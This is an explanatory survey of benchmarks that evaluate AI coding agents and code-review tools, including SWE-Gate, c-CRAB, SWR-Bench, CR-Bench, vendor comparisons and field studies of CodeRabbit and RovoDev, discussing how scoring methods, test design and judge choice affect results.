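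Four models each attempted every task twice, once with the constraint stated in plain language and once without it. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the patch fixed the bug and the percentage on which it also met the constraint.

| Model | Fixed the bug: constraint unstated | Fixed the bug: constraint stated | Did both: constraint unstated | Did both: constraint stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
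| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 41.3 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0 | 66.7 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6 | 61.7 | 36.3 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

Even when the constraint was stated, 221 of the 644 working fixes (34.3%) broke it. Comparing results with and without the stated constraint helps assess fairness, because it separates requirements that a model didn't guess from those it didn't meet when told. About 104 of GPT-5.5's working fixes broke the constraint when it was unstated, compared with 67 when it was stated. Stating it therefore prevented roughly a third of the violations, so bad guesses explain only part of the problem.

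All four models also fixed fewer bugs when the extra requirement was stated, and GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell by almost ten points. He and colleagues suggest that the constraint may have steered agents away from simpler fixes, but they ran each model only once per condition, so some of the difference could be chance.

The researchers discarded any task in which every plausible fix would satisfy the constraint, so the 34.3% comes from tasks where a violation is easy. It isn't an estimate of how often agents break constraints in ordinary work. Some constraints would also be unfair if left unstated. One requires an error message to name the unsupported data type, which helps users but is hard to deduce from a complaint that the program accepts bad data.

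Requirements that went beyond the reported failure were among the hardest to meet. GPT-5.5 complied in 63.0% of its working fixes when it had to apply the fix to related cases as well, compared with 81.6% when it had to distinguish a missing value from an empty one. The first constraint resembles FrontierCode's thoroughness.

SWE-Gate achieves this precision by covering less. It excludes review comments about naming, formatting and documentation, along with any that are too vague to test, and each task checks only one constraint. A patch can pass both sets of tests and still be badly designed. Claude Opus 4.8's split warnings would also pass any test that only runs the program, because the output is identical.

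## Code review scored by tests: c-CRAB

c-CRAB (pronounced "see-crab"), a benchmark from March 2026, grades a code review by testing the code that results from it. A coding agent revises a pull request using a review tool's comments, and a test then checks whether the revision fixes a problem that a human reviewer had raised. This avoids grading the review by comparing it with a human one, which is hard because two reviewers can describe the same defect in different words.

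### The same defect in different words

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduces c-CRAB with an example from python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chatbots. A bot can show its user a keyboard, which the program stores as a list of rows of buttons. A contributor added a check for lists nested too deeply. The check read the first item of the first row, `keyboard[0][0]`, without confirming that the first row was a list.

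A human reviewer objected that "we haven't yet established that the rows are sequences" and that the input `[1]` would cause an exception. OpenAI's Codex, reviewing the same code, commented that `keyboard[0][0]` "is accessed before validating shape/contents". It listed `[1]` among the inputs that could crash the function instead of making it return `False`.

The two comments raise the same concern, but their BLEU-4 score is 0 out of 100. BLEU-4, a measure from machine translation, counts the runs of one to four words that two texts share. In its basic form, it is zero if they share no run of four. Two other measures of overlap gave 7 and 21. A measure that converts each comment into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning gave 55, which is still hardly a clear match.

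BLEU-4 was nevertheless one of the most common ways to score generated review comments, according to the survey *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025). It can also give a high score to an irrelevant comment. *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the human reviewer wrote "swallow?", asking whether the code silently ignored an error. A tool's comment, "stringbuilder?", was unrelated but scored 70.71 because the question marks matched. "Unnecessary call to super" scored only 17.53 against "We don't need super here", although the two comments make the same point.

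Jiang and colleagues had people grade 5,164 generated comments, and BLEU's correlation with those grades was only 0.22. Scoring by meaning raised the correlation to a still modest 0.47. Many newer benchmarks use a language model to judge whether two comments match. Zhang and colleagues object that such a judge can give different answers on different runs and may accept a comment that identifies the right problem but proposes a poor fix.

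### Turning a comment into a test

c-CRAB starts from the pull requests in *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), an earlier review benchmark made from Python projects. The table shows how many remained after each stage of preparation.

| Stage | Pull requests | Human comments |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 671 | 1,313 |
| Filter the comments | 410 | 595 |
| Set up each project so that it runs | 410 | 595 |
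| Write a test for each comment | 339 | 481 |
| Check that an agent can use the comment | 184 | 234 |

The filter removed more than half of the comments. To develop it, two of the researchers labelled 100 comments by hand and adjusted the instructions to GPT-5.2 until its choices were precise enough. The filter kept comments that identified a specific problem a test could verify, and dropped requests for clarification, acknowledgements, praise and concerns too subjective to test. It would probably also have dropped "Do we want to accept blank dates at all?", the useful question about the invented address book. Tufano, who regards review as a conversation, notes that c-CRAB keeps only comments that can be checked objectively.

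GPT-5.2 then wrote a test for each remaining comment, using the code from before and after the human programmer addressed the comment. Like SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests, each test had to fail on the earlier version and pass on the later one. The model had up to three attempts, with the error messages from each failed attempt to guide the next. For the chatbot library, it wrote a short test that calls the function with `[1]` and checks that the function returns `False` without raising an exception.

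In the last stage, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, revised each pull request using the human comment but without seeing the test. If no revision passed the test within a fixed number of attempts, the researchers discarded the comment, so that they could attribute later failures to the review rather than to the agent making the repairs. This stage removed 247 comments, slightly more than it kept.

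To evaluate a review tool, the researchers give it the pull request and its description. The same fixing agent revises the code using the tool's comments, and the grader runs the tests. The tool's score is the percentage of tests that the revised code passes.

### The scores

Zhang and colleagues tested four tools: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cognition's Devin Review and the open-source PR-Agent. The table separates the 42 tests that run the project's code from the 192 that inspect its source text.

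| Review tool | Comments per pull request | Passes on 42 tests that run code | Passes on 192 tests that inspect source text | All 234 tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 16 | 59 | 32.1 |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 13 | 45 | 24.8 |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 16 | 38 | 23.1 |
| Codex | 1.8 | 16 | 31 | 20.1 |

At least one of the four reviews led to a pass on 97 of the tests (41.5%). The best tool alone accounted for 75 of these, so the tools' successes overlapped only partly.

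The ranking doesn't reflect how much a maintainer would have to read. Claude Code and Devin Review each posted about four times as many comments as Codex, which gave them more chances to raise the same issues as the human reviewer. Codex had one pass for every 7 comments, Claude Code one for every 18 and Devin Review one for every 23. A team with little time for review might reasonably prefer Codex, even though it ranks last.

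Most of the comments that earned no credit may still have been useful. Two annotators examined 92 comments from the four tools on six randomly chosen pull requests and judged 77 of them (84%) useful. The share for individual tools ranged from 78% to 94%. The benchmark has only 234 tests, whereas if 84% of all 3,528 comments the tools posted were useful, there would be nearly 3,000 useful comments, though many would repeat each other.

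That extrapolation is shaky because six pull requests are a small sample. The standard was also generous, since a comment counted as useful if it pointed out a valid issue or suggested an improvement. A maintainer might agree that a suggestion is an improvement and still not want to spend time on it. But given the check, the low scores probably don't mean that the tools mostly produced nonsense.

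It is also unclear how many of the passes were due to the reviews. A capable agent told to revise code may notice a fault that no comment mentions, or remove it by accident while rewriting nearby lines. Zhang and colleagues report no control run in which the agent revises each pull request without a review. If the agent passed 10% of the tests unaided, the reviews might account for only about half of Codex's 20.1%.

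### Worse than humans?

These scores don't show that AI tools review code much worse than people do. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, concluded from a similar benchmark of 350 pull requests that AI review "remains far below human expert performance". Eight models found between 15% and 31% of the issues that human reviewers had flagged. But the benchmark used those reviewers' comments as the answer key and didn't test any human experts on the same task.

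Zhang and colleagues list human reviewers at 100% on c-CRAB because the last stage of preparation discarded every comment that hadn't led the fixing agent to pass the tests. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well people review code. They describe a clear gap between human reviewers and the tools, but also warn that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a poor review.

Before that stage there were 481 tests, and an agent given the human comments had passed only 234 of them, or 49%. For the other 247, some comments may have been too brief for an agent to act on, and some tests may have been faulty. The tools never attempted those 247 tests, so 49% can't be compared directly with their scores either. It does show how much the human score depends on which tests the researchers kept. Even on the final 234, a fresh run with the same human comments could score below 100%, because an agent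 that succeeds once may fail the next time.

In a fairer comparison, a second group of people would review the same pull requests without seeing the original comments, and the agent would work from their reviews. These reviewers would almost certainly score below 100%, given that METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the patches their own projects had merged.

The second group would also lose credit for noticing issues the first had missed. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Nanjing University and Alibaba, shows how much the original reviewers can leave out. The researchers took 200 pull requests with 391 issues from human comments, generated further comments with six models, and had 80 experienced engineers check them. This added 1,114 valid issues, so the original reviewers had found 26% of the full list of 1,505.

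That figure is no fairer to people than 100% is, because AI tools supplied every addition to the list. The list leaves out any issue that both the original reviewers and the tools missed. The count also doesn't show how much each issue matters, and a reviewer may have noticed some of the smaller ones and decided not to mention them.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 public review tasks on which an agent beats the human reviewers. The reviewers caught the bug before the merge in half of the tasks and missed it in the rest, where someone fixed it later, so they score 50% by design. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, averaged 71.9% when the researchers counted its five top-ranked findings on each task.

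The human score is again a result of the benchmark's design. The agent found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. If the benchmark had contained 900 caught bugs and 100 missed ones, the reviewers would have scored 90% and the agent 78%. Yang and colleagues found roughly equal numbers of caught and missed bugs in the projects they searched, but note that the balance would differ in projects with more or less thorough reviews.

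The 79.6% is the closer counterpart to a c-CRAB score, since both concern problems that a human reviewer raised. It is much higher partly because the models had improved. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, found 59.1% of the same bugs. CRBugBench also leaves out comments about style and naming, and a panel of three language models judges whether a finding matches the known bug. The agent doesn't have to recommend the human reviewer's fix, which c-CRAB often requires.

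Neither benchmark directly penalizes a tool for mistaken comments. On c-CRAB, a useless comment lowers the score only if it distracts the fixing agent or leads it to break something a test covers. Every pull request in c-CRAB also contains at least one problem, so it can't measure false alarms.

### Tests that read the source

Zhang and colleagues classify 82.1% of the tests in c-CRAB as structural, meaning that they search the source text for particular patterns or check which functions and settings it provides. Some requests, such as renaming a variable, can only be tested this way. But like the narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified, structural tests can fail a valid fix that differs from the expected one. A test that runs the code can accept any fix that produces the right behaviour.

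One structural test comes from PostHog, an analytics product. A contributor had added a database field for a list of column names, with a limit of 200 characters per name. The human reviewer asked for a `TextField`, which has no such limit, and mistakenly warned that three 60-character names would use up the space. Claude Code also objected to the limit, and suggested either documenting it or raising it to 400 characters to match a similar field in the project.

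The test checks the source for `TextField`, so the revision based on Claude Code's review failed. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a strength of the method. They asked a language model to judge the two comments, and it treated them as the same concern even though only the human reviewer's suggestion removed the limit. `TextField` is arguably the better solution. But c-CRAB gives Claude Code's review the same credit as one that never mentioned the field, even though Claude Code found the problem, described the limit more accurately than the reviewer, and proposed a fix that a maintainer might have accepted.

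To check the quality of the tests, two of the researchers independently judged whether each test from 50 randomly chosen pull requests captured the reviewer's concern. They agreed 84% of the time. The researchers don't report the share of tests that both judges considered faithful. They attribute the disagreements to tests that covered only part of a comment or were too closely tied to one implementation.

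The tests that run code avoid most of this difficulty, but there are only 42 of them. Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent each passed 16, or 38.1%. The 95% confidence interval for that score is roughly 25% to 53%, so Devin Review's 13 passes aren't clearly worse. Claude Code passed 28 more tests than Codex overall, and that entire lead comes from the structural group. Claude Code wrote more comments, which may have made it more likely to suggest the exact edit a test required. The fixing agent was also Claude Code, and it might work better from reviews written by the same product. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

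Tests that run code can also be too lenient. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, describes a function that should accept only positive quantities. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3, and the programmer makes it reject negative numbers but not zero. A test that checks only −3 would pass. The test for the chatbot library has the same weakness, because it tries `[1]` but not the empty lists that Codex also warned about. A revision that still crashed on empty lists would pass, even though Codex's review covered more cases than the human one.

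Alenezi measured this kind of error with artificial revision histories of small Python programs. Checks written only from the review comments marked a problem as fixed in 13% of the cases where it was still present. The rate on real pull requests could be quite different, but some of c-CRAB's passes are probably partial fixes.

A c-CRAB score measures how often a tool's review leads one particular agent to make the change that one human reviewer wanted, as far as a short test can detect. The score is useful to maintainers who want a tool to predict what they will ask for, but it is a poor estimate of how many of the defects in a pull request the tool would find.

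### What the tools and the reviewers noticed

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the comments by subject. The tools commented more often than people on unusual inputs and on missing or weak tests, and much less often on design, documentation and maintainability. The proportions were similar for security, efficiency, compatibility and error handling.

The pass rates followed much the same pattern: tools did best where the human reviewer had raised a problem with unusual inputs or incorrect behaviour, and did poorly on design and documentation. On maintainability, the four tools passed between 7.9% and 27.0% of the tests. These tests more often have to check for a particular change to the text than for a particular result, so their strictness may explain part of the difference.

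It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Yang and colleagues found a similar division without using tests. After adjusting for factors such as the size of the change, they found that people did relatively better on maintainability problems, and agents on severe bugs and reliability. If people and agents tend to notice different things, using both should catch more than either does alone. On CRBugBench, people and the best agent together caught 82.1% of the bugs, although that total depends on the same even split as the human score of 50%.

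Some of the issues the tools missed depended on information outside the pull request. In the machine-learning project PyTorch Lightning, a reviewer asked a contributor to write `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` instead of `IS_COLAB`, to match the existing code. A tool that reads only the patch has no basis for this comment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that projects record such conventions in a file that agents read, such as `AGENTS.md`, but they didn't test whether this improves the reviews.

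## Code review scored by precision and recall: SWR-Bench and CR-Bench

SWR-Bench and CR-Bench compare a review with a list of known problems, whereas c-CRAB relies on tests. The list lets them count both the reviewer's mistaken comments and the problems it missed, but the scores depend heavily on how complete the list is. Companies that sell review tools have run similar benchmarks and reached conflicting conclusions about which tool is best.

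### F1 when some changes are sound

F1, which combines precision and recall, can also penalise objections to sound changes if a benchmark calculates it over all the pull requests together. Suppose a reviewer reads two pull requests. The first has two faults, and the reviewer posts three comments, one of which identifies a fault. The second is sound, but the reviewer objects to it anyway. Over both pull requests, the reviewer found one of two faults (recall 0.5) and was right in one of four comments (precision 0.25):

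F1 = 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.33

If the reviewer had left the sound change alone, precision would have been 0.33 and F1 would have been 0.4.

An extra false alarm and an extra missed fault lower F1 by the same amount. A team that maintains payment software may care far more about missed faults, so a more general score includes a weight, β:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

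F1 is the case where β is 1. F0.5 favours precision and F2 favours recall. The choice of score has a large effect on rankings. For CodeReviewBench, Zhang and colleagues ranked 15 tools by precision, recall and these three F scores, and ten of the tools reached the top five on at least one measure. None of these scores reflects how serious a fault is. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) therefore adds a version of F1 in which a critical finding counts four times as much as a medium one.

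### SWR-Bench: a thousand pull requests, half of them sound

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 pull requests from the 12 Python projects in SWE-bench. It first appeared in September 2025 and has since been revised. In 500 of the pull requests, human reviewers asked for at least one substantial change. The other 500 needed none, so any problem a tool reports in them counts as a false alarm.

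The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro read the discussion and revisions of each pull request three times to find out what reviewers had asked for, and kept only the pull requests on which all three readings agreed. They also traced later bug fixes back to the changes that had caused the bugs, and removed pull requests whose faults the original reviewers had missed. Five graduate students then checked the labels, two per pull request, and dropped cases where the only requested changes concerned formatting or documentation.

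The sound pull requests are about the same size as those that needed changes, so a model can't guess which are which by counting lines. A pull request counts as sound if nobody requested a substantial change and no later fix exposed a fault, so some sound ones may still contain bugs.

The best of the seven review tools was PR-Agent, which the paper calls PR-Review. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had a precision of 16.7%, a recall of 23.2% and an F1 of 19.4%. With GPT-5, its recall rose to 35.9% and its F1 to 20.9%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better.

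The published breakdown for Gemini 2.5 Pro implies that the tool reported about 670 problems in the 500 pull requests that needed changes and about 650 in the 500 that didn't. A maintainer could therefore hardly tell from the number of findings which pull requests needed work. Without the sound pull requests, the tool's precision would have been about 33%, twice as high.

The tool found 38% of the problems in pull requests with only one problem, but 9% in those with five or more. It also found 41% of the faults in the program's behaviour, a higher share than for matters such as code organisation. c-CRAB's results showed a similar pattern.

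Zeng and colleagues inspected 100 of the tool's false alarms about behaviour. In 48 of them, the tool had misunderstood the surrounding code. For example, it warned that a line in Astropy could crash if a variable held the wrong kind of value, although the same change guaranteed the right kind. Another 16 were too vague to act on. None of the five named categories covered valid problems missing from the list. Either such problems were rare, or the researchers treated the list as correct when they classified the comments.

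### A model as the judge

In SWR-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash divides each review into separate findings, then checks for each listed problem whether any finding identifies it.

Zeng and colleagues report about 90% agreement between this method and people. In their test, three experts and several model judges matched the findings in 100 reviews. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.71 and 0.87 for every pair of judges, human or model.

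Language models agree with people less when they score quality directly than when they match comments to known defects. Three experts compared 1,000 pairs of reviews and chose the better one in each pair. The matching method agreed with the experts nearly as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.53 to 0.62. When the same model scored each review's quality out of ten, its kappas were only 0.31 to 0.45. BLEU, which measures shared wording, did worse than chance. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with people was also higher when it matched comments to known defects (0.67) than when it scored their quality (0.55).

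This is good evidence that a model can match comments to the list. But the experts and the models used the same list, so their agreement doesn't show that the list was complete or that an unmatched comment was wrong.

### Merging several reviews

A model that reviews the same change twice often finds different problems. When Zeng and colleagues ran one model five times on SWR-Bench, only 27 of the roughly 950 listed problems turned up in every run. They therefore had PR-Agent review each change several times and asked a model to merge the reviews and discard mistaken points.

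The largest gain came from merging ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which raised F1 from 15.25% to 21.91%, a relative increase of 43.67%. Recall more than doubled, from 13.9% to 30.4%. Precision, calculated from the F1 and recall figures, stayed at about 17%, so about five in six comments were still false alarms by the benchmark's count.

The gain was smaller for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose F1 rose from 19.4% to 23.8% with five merged reviews. But five merged reviews by the Flash model scored slightly higher than one by Pro and cost less than two-thirds as much.

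### CR-Bench: bugs, suggestions and noise

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), released in March by a team at the software company Nutanix, turns SWE-bench's repair tasks into review tasks. The team ran `git blame`, which shows the revision that last edited each line, on the lines changed by each human fix to find the pull request that had introduced the bug. The reviewer must find the bug in that earlier pull request.

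In one task, a Django function removes punctuation from the end of a web address. It finds the cutting point in one encoding of the address but applies it to another, which can leave stray characters outside the link.

CR-Bench includes a SWE-bench task only if the bug came from a single pull request and a language model judged that a careful reviewer could have caught it. This left 584 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks. CR-Bench tests reviewers on the 174 of these that came from SWE-bench Verified.

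Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorts every comment into one of three categories. A bug hit identifies the known bug. A valid suggestion makes a sound point about something else. Noise is wrong, irrelevant or trivial, such as a warning that a change to Django won't run on versions of Python older than 2.7. Two measures then show how much of the review is worth reading:

usefulness rate = (bug hits + valid suggestions) / all comments

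signal-to-noise ratio = (bug hits + valid suggestions) / noise

If 100 comments include 5 bug hits, 75 valid suggestions and 20 noise comments, the usefulness rate is 80% and the signal-to-noise ratio is 4. Either measure can be calculated from the other. Precision is only 5%, because it counts only bug hits as correct.

Pereira and colleagues compared two kinds of reviewer. The single-pass reviewer reads the diff once and writes its comments. The iterating reviewer, which uses a method called Reflexion, does the same, then rereads its review with instructions to look for bugs it missed.

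| Reviewer | Model | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) | Usefulness rate (%) | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass | GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 83.6 | 5.11 |
| Iterating | GPT-5.2 | 32.8 | 5.1 | 8.8 | 66.1 | 1.95 |
| Single-pass | GPT-5-mini | 18.4 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 74.3 | 2.89 |
| Iterating | GPT-5-mini | 27.6 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 47.7 | 0.91 |

Iterating helped both models find more bugs, but it also increased the share of their comments that were useless, or noise. This share rose from 16% to 34% for GPT-5.2 and to more than half for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2's F1 still improved, so F1 alone does not reveal the increase in noise.

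F1 is a poor measure here because each pull request has only one listed bug. A reviewer that found every bug and also made seven other valid comments on each pull request would have a precision of 12.5% and an F1 of 22%.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), published by the same team in November, dropped F1 and the signal-to-noise ratio. Iterating improved recall and usefulness for all four models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also the judge in March, rated 82% of GPT-5.2's single-pass comments as useful, and 90% of the comments it made when iterating. A change of judge model therefore can't explain the reversal, though different instructions to the reviewers or the judge might. The March result is weak evidence that iterating reviewers are noisier in general.

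The new version also shows how much usefulness ratings depend on the judge. Three models assessed the same single-pass comments by GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.4 rated 95.5% of them useful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 74.8% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 36.6%, which correspond to signal-to-noise ratios of about 21, 3 and 0.6. The judges differed much less on the share of known bugs the comments had found, which they estimated at 21% to 26%.

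People also disagree about which comments are noise. When three experienced developers sorted 60 comments into the three categories, agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 48% to 75%. A tool can also have a high usefulness rate while missing nearly all the known bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist averaged a 78% usefulness rate but found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

### Where the "real" problems come from

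SWR-Bench takes its list of issues from human review comments. The list covers design and maintainability as well as bugs, but it also includes personal preferences and leaves out issues the reviewers overlooked or chose not to mention. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found with AACR-Bench that such omissions can be large.

CR-Bench's bugs have better evidence behind them, because each one caused a problem that someone reported and fixed. The benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed yet, bugs that arose from several pull requests together, and code that is confusing but works. The original human reviewers would score close to zero on CR-Bench, because the projects had merged every bug in it. That score, like the reviewers' 100% on c-CRAB, would result from how the researchers chose the tasks.

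A third approach is to inject the bugs. Qodo's *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review* describes taking 100 merged pull requests and using a language model to add violations of each project's coding rules. Qodo then added one to three bugs to each pull request, such as a mishandled edge case or a resource that the program never releases. The injected faults are known exactly, and the method can be used on private code. But a model's mistakes may not resemble those that programmers make, and the original code may already contain faults. Qodo checked the original code for faults and added those it found to the list, for a total of 580 issues.

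*Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different form of injection. A model writes its own version of a real change from a description, and a comparison with the merged code produces a checklist of problems. One pull request in ten has no bugs, and the expected answer for those is "No comment". Two versions of a change can differ and both be right, so some items on the checklist may be matters of choice rather than real problems.

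All three methods can leave valid problems off the list. As in the birthday example, correct comments about those problems then count as false alarms. An incomplete list can also inflate recall. Suppose a change has ten real faults, six of them listed, and a reviewer finds eight, including five of the listed ones. The reviewer's measured recall is 5/6, or 83%, but its true recall is 8/10, or 80%.

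Zhang and colleagues found signs of such gaps in CodeReviewBench's own list of 136 issues in 50 pull requests. They grouped 20 tools' comments that matched no listed issue. In 41 groups, at least three independent families of tools raised the same concern. Ten tools, for example, reported the same off-by-one error in a style sheet. Some of these concerns were minor, and tools with similar training may make the same mistakes, but the researchers confirmed that many of the most common ones were genuine bugs. They also judged at least three of the listed issues wrong or debatable.

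Some researchers avoid counting unlisted findings as errors. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports no precision, on the grounds that the figure would be misleading. In SWE-PRBench, Kumar has the judge label correct but unlisted comments "plausible", a category similar to CR-Bench's valid suggestions, and doesn't penalise them. This approach is fairer to the reviewer, but the judge must assess these comments without a reference, and CR-Bench's three judges disagreed most on comments of this kind.

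### Three vendors, three winners

Vendors' own benchmarks consistently rank the vendor's tool first, according to Zhang and colleagues. Augment, Tenki and Qodo all sell review tools, and each came first in its own test. In *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects*, Utture (2025) reported an F1 of 59% for the tool made by Augment, his employer, ten points ahead of Cursor's. Tenki's *AI Code Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) reported 41.7% for Tenki's tool, and Qodo reported 60.1% for its own.

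Augment and Tenki each used 50 pull requests from the same five projects: Sentry, Grafana, Cal.com, Discourse and Keycloak. Neither tested the other's product or Qodo's, but four tools appear in both comparisons.

| Tool | Augment's test: precision (%) | Augment's test: recall (%) | Augment's test: F1 (%) | Tenki's test: precision (%) | Tenki's test: recall (%) | Tenki's test: F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
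| Cursor | 60 | 41 | 49 | 51.3 | 32.0 | 39.4 |
| Greptile | 45 | 45 | 45 | 15.9 | 36.1 | 22.1 |
| CodeRabbit | 36 | 43 | 39 | 25.0 | 28.7 | 26.7 |
| GitHub Copilot | 20 | 34 | 25 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 21.4 |

Greptile's precision was nearly three times as high in Augment's test as in Tenki's. Product updates between the tests may explain some of the difference, but the lists of problems also differed. Tenki used a list of 122 bugs, while Augment started with a set that Greptile had created, with one known bug per pull request. Utture's team added issues after reading each pull request and checking the issues against the tools' output. This makes the list more complete, but a company that adds more of its own tool's findings than its rivals' raises its own scores, while the rivals' unlisted findings still count as false alarms. Utture doesn't say which tools' output the team used.

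Qodo's list of issues suits a tool that enforces coding rules, which is one of Qodo's selling points. Each of the 100 pull requests has at most three injected bugs, so at least 280 of the 580 issues must be something else, mainly rule violations. However, Qodo gave every tool a file containing the rules.

Results also depend on the tools' settings. Tenki and Qodo ran the tools with their default settings, which determine how readily each tool comments. Tenki's figures imply that its own tool posted about 280 comments on the 50 pull requests, compared with 76 for Cursor and 8 for Graphite. Qodo reported results for two configurations of its own product, one selective and one exhaustive.

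Tenki correctly advertises that it caught 1.9 times as many bugs as the next-best reviewer (84 to 44), but its F1 was only 0.8 points higher than that of Devin, which Tenki lists separately as a coding agent. On F0.5, which gives more weight to precision, the order reverses, with Cursor scoring 46%, Devin 45% and Tenki 34%.

The three companies also had different rules for what counts as finding a problem. Tenki used three language models and required two of them to agree that a comment pinpointed the faulty code and explained its effect. Qodo used a model as the judge and required the correct file and line as well as an accurate description, so a correct warning in the wrong place counted as both a false alarm and a miss. Utture doesn't explain how his team decided whether a comment matched a problem. None of the companies reports how often its judgments agreed with those of independent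 experts.

An independent benchmark can also have several winners. Martian, which maintains CodeReviewBench, doesn't sell any of the tools it ranks. Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks* notes that CodeRabbit advertises first place on CodeReviewBench, while Baz, another vendor, advertised first place for precision in February 2026. In Zhang and colleagues' results for February to April 2026, CodeRabbit ranked first of 15 tools for recall and fourteenth for precision.

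## Review comments in daily use: CodeRabbit on GitHub

Developers who receive a review tool's comments decide which ones to act on, and researchers can use those decisions to assess the tool without a list of known problems. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, July 2026) did this for CodeRabbit, the most-installed code review app on GitHub's marketplace. The study covered 31,073 of CodeRabbit's comments and the developers' replies, from 10,191 pull requests in 239 projects. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

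### Judging acceptance from replies

Lin and colleagues sorted 297 of the comments by hand, based on the developers' replies, and GPT-5.1 labelled the rest. Its labels agreed fairly well with the researchers' on the hand-sorted cases (a kappa of 0.74). A reply such as "fixed in new commit" counted as acceptance, as did opening an issue to deal with the problem later. The researchers didn't check whether developers made the changes.

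The instructions to GPT-5.1 favoured rejection. If a reply showed no agreement or intention to act, and didn't tag another person, the model had to label it a rejection. A developer's reply of "Are you sure?" to CodeRabbit would therefore have counted as a rejection.

A bigger limitation is that developers replied to only 9% of the 332,693 comments CodeRabbit posted in these projects, and the 36.4% acceptance rate covers only those. Someone who agrees with a comment may fix the code without replying, and someone who disagrees may ignore it. The true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 3.4%, if developers ignored every comment they didn't answer, to 94%, if they silently acted on all of them. Developers may also be more likely to reply when they disagree than when they simply fix the code.

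### Why developers said no

The table shows the reasons for rejection as percentages of all 31,073 comments.

| Reason | Example | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The problem didn't exist | CodeRabbit warned of an endless loop that the server already prevented | 24.4 |
| The developer had chosen a compromise | It asked for error handling in an early prototype | 13.3 |
| The developer preferred another style | It offered to shorten tests that were repetitive but readable | 10.3 |
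| The comment was outside the pull request's scope | It raised a styling concern when the change only reworked one component | 5.7 |
| Someone had already dealt with it | It recommended opening an issue that already existed | 2.6 |

Lin and colleagues class comments under compromises and preferences as valid but unwanted by the developer. They class comments under the other three reasons as invalid, and these make up about 33% of the total.

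When CodeRabbit reported a problem that didn't exist, it had misread the code under review in 43% of cases and misunderstood how the wider system worked in another 43%. In most of the rest, it hadn't taken into account code in other files.

Developers rejected comments about the program's behaviour and comments about maintainability at nearly the same rate, 56.2% and 56.7%. But they called 35.1% of the behaviour comments invalid, compared with 25.1% of the maintainability comments. They more often rejected maintainability comments because of a preference or a deliberate compromise.

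The share of accepted comments rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025. The overall figure of 36.4% combines early and late versions of CodeRabbit, so it probably understates how the tool performs today.

### Rejected by developers, useful to annotators

The 56.3% rejection rate seems to conflict with the hand check for c-CRAB, in which Zhang and colleagues report that 84% of a small sample of comments were useful. Much of the difference arises because the annotators only had to judge the comment, while a developer who agrees with one also has to edit the code, rerun the tests and perhaps wait for another review. An annotator could easily find the request for error handling in a prototype useful even if the developer doesn't want it.

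About 67% of the CodeRabbit comments were accepted, discussed, or valid but unwanted. Including those that were merely out of scope brings the total to 73%. That total is much closer to 84%, which has a margin of error of at least 7 points.

The rest of the gap could have several causes. The c-CRAB sample came from four other tools, tested in 2026, and included comments that no developer would have answered. The annotators probably knew the projects less well than the developers did. An annotator might, for example, have believed the warning about an endless loop, because dismissing it required knowing what the server did.

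### Judging acceptance from the code

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, measured acceptance by code changes instead of replies. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a year in which the company's review tool, RovoDev, posted over 54,000 comments in more than 1,900 internal repositories. A comment counts as resolved if an engineer changes the lines it refers to and fixes the issue in the next commit (a saved revision). Over one week in July 2025, engineers resolved 38.7% of RovoDev's comments and 44.5% of human reviewers' comments.

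This method includes developers who never reply, but it can miss a fix made in another file or a later pull request. RovoDev also filters its comments before posting them, using a small model that Atlassian trained on more than 50,000 earlier comments, each labelled by whether an engineer had resolved it. This gave the tool an advantage, because Atlassian selected comments for the same outcome it used to evaluate them.

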